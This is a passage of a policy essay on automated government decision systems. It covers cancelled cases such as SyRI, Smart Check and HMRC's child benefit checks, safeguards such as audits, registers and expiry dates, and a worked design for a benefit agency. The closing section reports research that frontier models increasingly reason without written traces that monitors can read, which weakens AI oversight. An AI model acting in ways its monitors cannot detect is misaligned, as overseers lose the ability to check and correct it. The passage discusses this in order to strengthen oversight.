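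A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's short summary, argues that immortal institutions with conflicting values will compete, and that natural selection could start again among them. MacAskill's longer paper partly answers this by suggesting that rivals could sign treaties and build AI to enforce them. That might work between two powers that can inspect each other's machines, but it becomes harder with twenty, any of which might gain by cheating.

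The speed of change may be a more immediate concern than permanent lock-in. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the technological changes of the past hundred years happening in ten. On that timetable, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Courts and parliaments would also have much less time to respond. Ending Robodebt's income averaging took about four years. If technology moved ten times as fast, a similar delay would span forty years' worth of change at today's pace.

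### Systems that governments abandoned

So far, governments have often managed to stop automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, identified 61 cancelled systems across Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The most common reason for cancellation was doubt about whether the systems worked. Without knowing how many harmful systems are still running, nobody can say how likely such a system is to be stopped.

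The Dutch system SyRI let public bodies combine records on subjects such as work, tax, benefits and housing, then used a secret risk model to pick out people in poorer neighbourhoods who might be committing fraud. A coalition of civil-rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

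SyRI was easy to give up. Investigators had used it in only a handful of projects, and the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that it had not caught any fraudsters. Benefits offices still had their usual ways of investigating people, so no claimant went unpaid when SyRI stopped.

Britain dropped a much bigger system in four days. In August 2020, after the pandemic had forced schools to cancel exams, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed and lowered almost 40% of them in England. The pupils all learned their results on the same morning, compared them and protested. The government could reverse the decision quickly because the teachers' grades were still on file. Horizon's victims, by contrast, worked in separate branches, the Post Office told many of them that nobody else had a problem, and there was no second set of accounts to fall back on.

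Amsterdam stopped even earlier. In 2023 the city tested a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, after trying hard to remove its biases. In the trial, the model was still biased and no better than the caseworkers, who had carried on with their normal work, so the city dropped it. This was far easier than it would have been after five years of use and a round of redundancies.

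These cases suggest that a system is easier to stop if its victims can find one another, if a court or parliament can overrule the agency, and if another way of doing the work still exists. They count against the idea that automation is already irreversible. They don't refute the long-run argument, because the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would have no independent courts, rival parties or disobedient staff, but all of these would have to disappear before such an institution could exist.

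A government can also bring back a practice that a court has stopped. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law that lets partnerships of public bodies, and in some cases private companies, pool data about people to look for fraud and crime. Its opponents call it "Super SyRI", after the system that a Dutch court had stopped.

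## Safeguards that do not depend on a single reviewer

A caseworker can stop a wrong suspension, but she can't decide whether her agency buys the software. Many reform proposals try to make the people who have that power use it before the harm occurs.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that rely on people to oversee government software. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies can do harm, because an agency can promise human review to defend a system it could not otherwise justify. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When people raised concerns, it described the algorithm as a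 mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the detectives, because they chose to put such a system into use.

Green proposes a two-stage process. In the first stage, the agency must justify the system in writing, starting with whether the use is acceptable at all. It must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Comparing savings with a fixed limit needs little discretion, so well-tested software could do most of the work. Deciding whether Ruth had a good reason for reporting her relatives' money late needs a lot, and if the software is also unreliable, Green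 would leave the decision entirely to people. In mixed cases, he would also start from human decisions and add software only if experiments show that it improves them.

If the plan includes a reviewer, the agency must show that she can do the job. Green suggests testing the arrangement first on ordinary volunteers, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who will use it. He also suggests monitoring it after launch. None of the policies he examined required such a test before launch.

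In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green's model for cities is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments there need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their reports at a public meeting.

One objection to Green's process is the delay it would cause. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) reports a government estimate that data analytics could save up to £6 billion a year in fraud and error. The National Audit Office has warned that this estimate leaves out the cost and effort of achieving the savings, but a year's delay would be expensive even if the savings were a fraction of that amount. Green would apply his process only to high-stakes decisions,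 so a program that schedules phone calls could probably skip it. He also notes that an agency without a new algorithm can still improve in other ways, as the Colorado trial of unemployment questionnaires suggested.

Councillors may also lack the expertise to judge a model. They can still ask how many wrong suspensions the reviewers caught in the test, which doesn't require reading the model's code. But the agency writes the report and can choose flattering measures. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, one setup was 69.6% accurate on the full set. When she kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, its accuracy rose to 79.0%, though none of its answers had changed. A council would need an independent adviser to notice this kind of selection.

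Political capture is harder to deal with. A majority may approve a harsh system that targets an unpopular minority, and a governing party can push its own minister's project through. The Dutch parliament's inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal blamed parliament itself, among others. Green's ban on unacceptable uses would apply before any vote, which helps if the ban is already law. Otherwise, democratic approval can give a bad system legitimacy, as a reviewer's signature can. A vote does at least put legislators on record, so voters know who is responsible.

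Agency leaders and vendors have the most reason to resist, since Green's process would move responsibility from the caseworker to them.

### Impact assessments

European law already requires part of what Green wants. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess the risks to people before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the organisation must also consult the data protection regulator if the risk remains high despite its precautions. The regulator can then advise against the plan or prohibit it.

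The AI Act also requires an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. According to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), this requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain other high-risk systems. They must describe, among other things, how long and how often they will use the system and whom it will affect. The EU has postponed this requirement, along with others.

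An agency must notify the regulator of this assessment but doesn't need the regulator's approval. As Yorke points out, the developers of most high-risk systems assess their own products, and the Act creates no universal process for independent approval.

The assessment also covers rights more than dependence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) recommends that organisations add a record of the alternatives, their dependence on suppliers and their options for leaving, and that they update the assessment whenever the model or provider changes significantly. An agency that did this would at least know the cost of leaving before it signed the contract.

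An assessment takes a few weeks of staff time, which is little compared with the losses from a failed system. Its main weakness is that the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead. Many agencies apparently don't write one, or don't tell the public about it. When the Dutch register of government algorithms reached 1,000 entries, only 5% included a fundamental rights assessment, according to the country's data protection authority.

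### Public registers

Outsiders can learn from a register of algorithms that a system exists, which they have to know before they can challenge it. According to Compact's *Beyond transparency*, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, promised in February 2023 that information on all government algorithms would be public by the end of the year.

The government missed that target by a wide margin. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that in October 2024 the national audit office found 433 AI systems in use, or previously in use, at 70 central government organisations. Only 5% were in the register, although not all had to be. According to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, the data protection authority later found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and it called for a legal duty to register.

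The Algorithm Register has since grown from 1,034 algorithms listed by 471 organisations in June 2025 to 1,450 listed by 513 in June 2026. But a finance ministry letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official gazette, scheduled the tax authority's entries for 2025 and the benefits office's for 2026. The benefits office, which now pays childcare allowance, was therefore among the last to publish, more than five years after the scandal brought down a cabinet.

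Britain has also been slow to fill its register, which had 125 records when the Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier. In February only 11 records mentioned fraud, and the technology department admitted that some systems were missing.

A good register entry can be useful. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, the welfare model the city later dropped, disclosed that the model used 15 data points and that the city would decide after a pilot whether to keep it. Journalists then obtained several versions of the algorithm, and data on how it had evaluated real applicants, through a public records request.

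Agencies worry that publishing too much about a system will help fraudsters. That is a reason to leave out the exact threshold, but not to hide that the system exists. Agencies may also fear embarrassment, so a register that depends on their cooperation will tend to omit the systems that most need scrutiny.

### Audits and the questions to ask

Auditors usually examine a system after it is already in use. National audit offices can demand records and report to parliament, but they generally can't order an agency to stop using a system. They do find problems; in 2022 the Dutch audit office examined nine government algorithms and concluded that six did not meet its basic requirements.

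Private audits have a weaker record. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, so outsiders could not tell which employers were breaking it.

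The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, could make audits more demanding. The EDPS wrote it so that EU institutions could assess themselves, and it is not a formal test of compliance. Most items ask whether a procedure exists. An auditor could turn them into questions that need a number or a record as an answer:

- What share of known errors did reviewers catch last quarter, and which manager saw the figure?
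- How many cases does a reviewer get in a shift, and what other work does she do at the same time?
- Who may halt the whole system, and what happened to the last person who did?
- When did staff last decide cases without the software, and how well did they do?
- When two people independently checked the same high-stakes decision, how often did they disagree?
- Did anybody revise the reviewers' training after the last software update?
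- After the last serious failure, what did the agency change apart from disciplining someone?

The third question is whether an operator who suspects a general fault can pause the system without fear of reprisal, which the EDPS calls "stop-the-line" authority. Ruth's caseworker had no such authority, so if she had noticed twenty funeral payments in a week, she could only have dealt with them one at a time.

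The EDPS also suggests auditing a sample of decisions, for instance 10%. That is plenty for estimating the rate of a common error, but it can miss a rare one. If a fault affects 20 people, a random 10% sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it affects five, the chance is 41%. Complaints and appeals therefore still matter, because people affected by a rare fault can report it even if their cases weren't sampled.

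Good audits need skilled staff and access to confidential data. The agency has a reason to limit that access, and a private auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason not to complain.

### Bans and limits on linking data

A ban removes the need for a reviewer because nobody may use the system. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned social scoring by public bodies and companies. The ban covers AI that evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. A city that refused a parent a nursery place because of unpaid parking fines and a low "citizen score" would probably break this ban.

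Much of what people fear from social scoring falls outside the AI Act's ban. A benefits agency may still score claimants for fraud if it uses relevant data and responds proportionately. The ban also doesn't cover simple rule-based programs. A similar ban in China might not have stopped the court blacklist or the red codes in Zhengzhou, because neither relied on a score. Before the Act passed, 62 civil society organisations asked for bans on social scoring and other uses, including predictive policing. Green notes that the Commission's original proposal labelled most of these uses "high-risk" rather than banning them.

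Limits on linking databases protect against a wider range of abuses, because they apply whatever the software does with the data. Legislators set them in advance, and a regulator or court can enforce them. Britain's National Fraud Initiative, which matches records from public and private bodies, may keep its data for only two years. According to the Public Accounts Committee, the law also stops the government from profiling individuals, so it can't use the fact that someone is a known fraudster to look for future fraud.

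These limits can keep Ruth from also losing her flat because of a wrong benefits flag, but they prevent some useful work, including finding people who are owed money. Professional Security's *Call for data analytics against fraud* reports that British departments can take months or years to negotiate a data-sharing agreement. The committee wants the Public Sector Fraud Authority to review the laws that restrict data sharing and tell Parliament where it needs more powers. Fraud investigators will usually support such changes, but the people the limits protect rarely know the limits exist.

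### Keeping a way back

All these safeguards can fail, so an agency also needs to be able to reverse its decision to use an AI system. That requires keeping what it would need to work without the system, such as skilled staff and usable records.

A legislature can give a system an expiry date, for example by authorising it for three years, after which it must stop unless legislators renew it. Supporters then have to build a majority to keep the system, instead of critics having to build one to end it. In American surveillance law, Congress let one power to collect business records lapse in March 2020 but renewed another, known as Section 702, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Renewal can become a formality, especially if the agency has no other way to do the work by then. Requiring a tested alternative, and fresh evidence six months before the vote, would help. Suppliers have reason to object, since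 a contract that may end in three years is worth less to them, and they will probably charge more for it.

An agency can roll out a system in stages, starting with a small number of cases and writing down in advance what would make it stop. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check at the pilot stage, although it had invested a great deal of time and money in it. The remaining biases included one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported reporting on the project.

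After a successful pilot, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, changed how it looked for parents who still claimed Child Benefit after leaving the country. It had compared claims with Home Office travel data, which record an intention to travel, so a family that books a flight and stays at home can appear to have left. In the 2024 pilot, staff first checked payroll records for signs that the parent still had a job in Britain. This removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anybody, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in incorrect payments.

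For the national roll-out in August 2025, HMRC couldn't get the experienced staff it had planned to use. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reports that HMRC hired temporary workers instead and moved the payroll check from the start to the end because it decided the check was too complicated for them to do first. HMRC also sent longer, more complex letters. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* found that many more eligible parents had their payments suspended as a result. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* puts the number of families at more than 17,000.

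The pilot had tested a process that HMRC then didn't use. A stopping rule would have helped, because a jump in the share of suspended parents who turned out to be eligible should have shown up within weeks. HMRC has since restored the early check and now gives parents a month to send evidence before suspending payments, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of HMRC's letter to MPs. It also planned to keep the number of new cases low until May 2026 to see whether the new process worked.

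An agency that uses software for its reviews can keep staff in reserve by having them do some reviews without it. Suppose the agency carries out 120,000 reviews a year and gives a random 5% of them to these caseworkers. If each of these 6,000 reviews takes 90 minutes longer, the agency would need 9,000 extra hours of work a year, or about six full-time jobs. It would keep people who can do the work and teach it, and it would get a fair comparison between the software and its staff. However, a finance ministry looking for savings will consider the six jobs unnecessary.

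A small reserve of staff can't take over all 120,000 reviews, which would need about 160 people at two hours per review. The manual fallback should therefore do less, for example by continuing everyone's payments and reviewing only the largest discrepancies. An agency could rehearse this for a day every few months with the software switched off. The rehearsal would reveal problems, such as an outdated paper form or a password to the old records that only one person knows, before the agency has to rely on the fallback. Managers with monthly targets won't want to lose a day's normal output to a rehearsal.

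**Data and contracts.** To change suppliers, an agency needs its records in a format that others can read, along with the rules, thresholds and past decisions. It also needs a set of old cases with known answers to test a replacement. The contract should oblige the supplier to help with the move at a price agreed before signing, while the agency can still choose another supplier. A supplier that profits from being hard to replace has an incentive to resist these terms. The EU's Data Act already requires many cloud providers to help customers switch, but the agency also needs staff who understand the program's rules.

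There is little evidence on how much expiry dates or exit clauses help with government AI in particular. The case for them rests mainly on what has happened without them, and they are a small burden compared with finding out after ten years that nobody can do the job by hand.

### A worked design for one benefit

Suppose Ruth's benefit agency wants to use software to find claimants whose savings are over the limit. It expects 10,000 reviews a month, leading to 4,000 suspensions. All the numbers here are invented, and a legislature might reasonably choose others.

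The software may continue a payment or put a claim in a queue, but it may not stop a payment. Before suspending a payment, a caseworker must speak to the claimant and give her a month to send evidence. Ruth would explain the funeral on the phone, and her payments would continue. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts a similar "queue-not-reject" rule as a hard constraint, citing the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Robodebt among its reasons.

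At first the software runs in one office without affecting decisions, and staff compare its proposals with their own decisions. It then expands to four offices, and finally to the whole country. Each stage must use the same letters, checks and kind of staff as the national version. The law authorises the system for three years.

Every month, a separate team rechecks 400 randomly chosen suspensions, or 10% of them, without seeing the software's output. The team reads the law and phones the claimant, because simply repeating the program's calculation would reproduce any mistake in its rules. The agency publishes these triggers before launch:

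| Measure | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions among the 400 rechecked | 20 or more in a month | No new suspensions |
| Planted errors that caseworkers catch, out of 100 | Fewer than 60 in a month | No new suspensions until workloads fall |
| Rate of wrong suspensions in any large group of claimants | Twice the overall rate over a year | No new suspensions based on the software's flags |
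| Median time to decide after a claimant sends evidence | More than 7 days | Suspended payments restart |

A larger sample makes the trigger more reliable. With a monthly sample of 400 and a trigger of 20 errors, the agency would get a false alarm in less than 2% of months if 3% of suspensions are wrong, and would miss the problem in about 1% of months if 8% are wrong. With a sample of 50 and a trigger of three errors, those figures rise to 19% and 23%.

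At an hour per case, the recheck needs about three full-time staff. A pause costs more. If each justified suspension saves £300 a month, delaying 3,880 of them by a month costs about £1.2 million, though the agency may recover some of this later. Ministers will be tempted to waive the trigger to avoid this cost, so an outside auditor should announce when the agency has reached the trigger, and only the legislature should be able to lift the pause before the agency has fixed the fault.

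The design still allows a lot of harm. Even at an error rate of 3%, the agency wrongly orders 120 suspensions a month, although the month's notice should let many of those people get the error corrected before the suspension takes effect. The legislature would have to accept that number publicly or pay for a better system.

### Measuring and protecting human influence

A well-run benefit system could still be part of a society in which people matter less and less. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes four kinds of response to that larger problem.

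They want researchers to measure how much influence people have, so that a decline becomes visible. Besides AI's share of the economy, researchers could measure how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how large a part AI plays in writing laws. Such figures would need careful interpretation, because the share of laws that AI drafts does not show whether elected legislators decided what is in them or whether anyone read them. A benefits agency could contribute simpler numbers, such as how many of its staff can decide a claim unaided.

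Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human decisions in critical areas, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, or taxing the income AI generates. These measures would cost companies money, and a country that adopted them alone might lose business to its rivals. Companies and their governments therefore have reason to resist, even if everyone would be better off with a common rule.

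The paper suggests strengthening people's control through faster and more representative democratic processes, and through AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests. A delegate could help someone like Ruth, who had no time to study benefit law in the week of a funeral, but she would then depend on whoever built it.

Finally, the paper calls for research on how to keep a whole system of companies, states and AI aligned with people's interests. It argues that making each AI follow its designers' intentions isn't enough. For example, obedient AI could help an insurer and its rival both refuse more claims. This is more a research topic than a policy, and the paper says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

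### AI that checks other AI

Software is an attractive way to supervise systems that work too fast for people, because it can check every decision an agency makes, while a human auditor may check one in ten. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and an independent checker misses a fifth of those errors, only 1% of cases end up wrong and unnoticed.

That calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Two models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes. When all eight of Yorke's setups agreed on an answer, that answer still differed from the human coders' 21% of the time, though some of the coders' labels may have been wrong. A checker from another company, or an ordinary program that recalculates the savings rule, would probably share fewer faults with the system it checks.

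AI agents pose a further problem because they may act in ways that a monitor can't detect. Developers commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning, and to block harmful steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, the most capable available, and reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. For example, recent models can solve more hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

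The finding matters little for a program that adds up bank deposits, because an auditor can repeat every step, but much more for governments such as the United Arab Emirates that plan to hand long chains of work to agents. The less a monitor can see, the stronger the case for limiting which systems an agent can use. Vendors will object that these limits make their agents less useful, and sometimes that will be true.

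Running a second model to check the first also costs money, though far less than employing people to read everything. Because the second model is cheaper, an agency may use it as a reason to dismiss its human auditors, the only people who could discover that it has stopped working.
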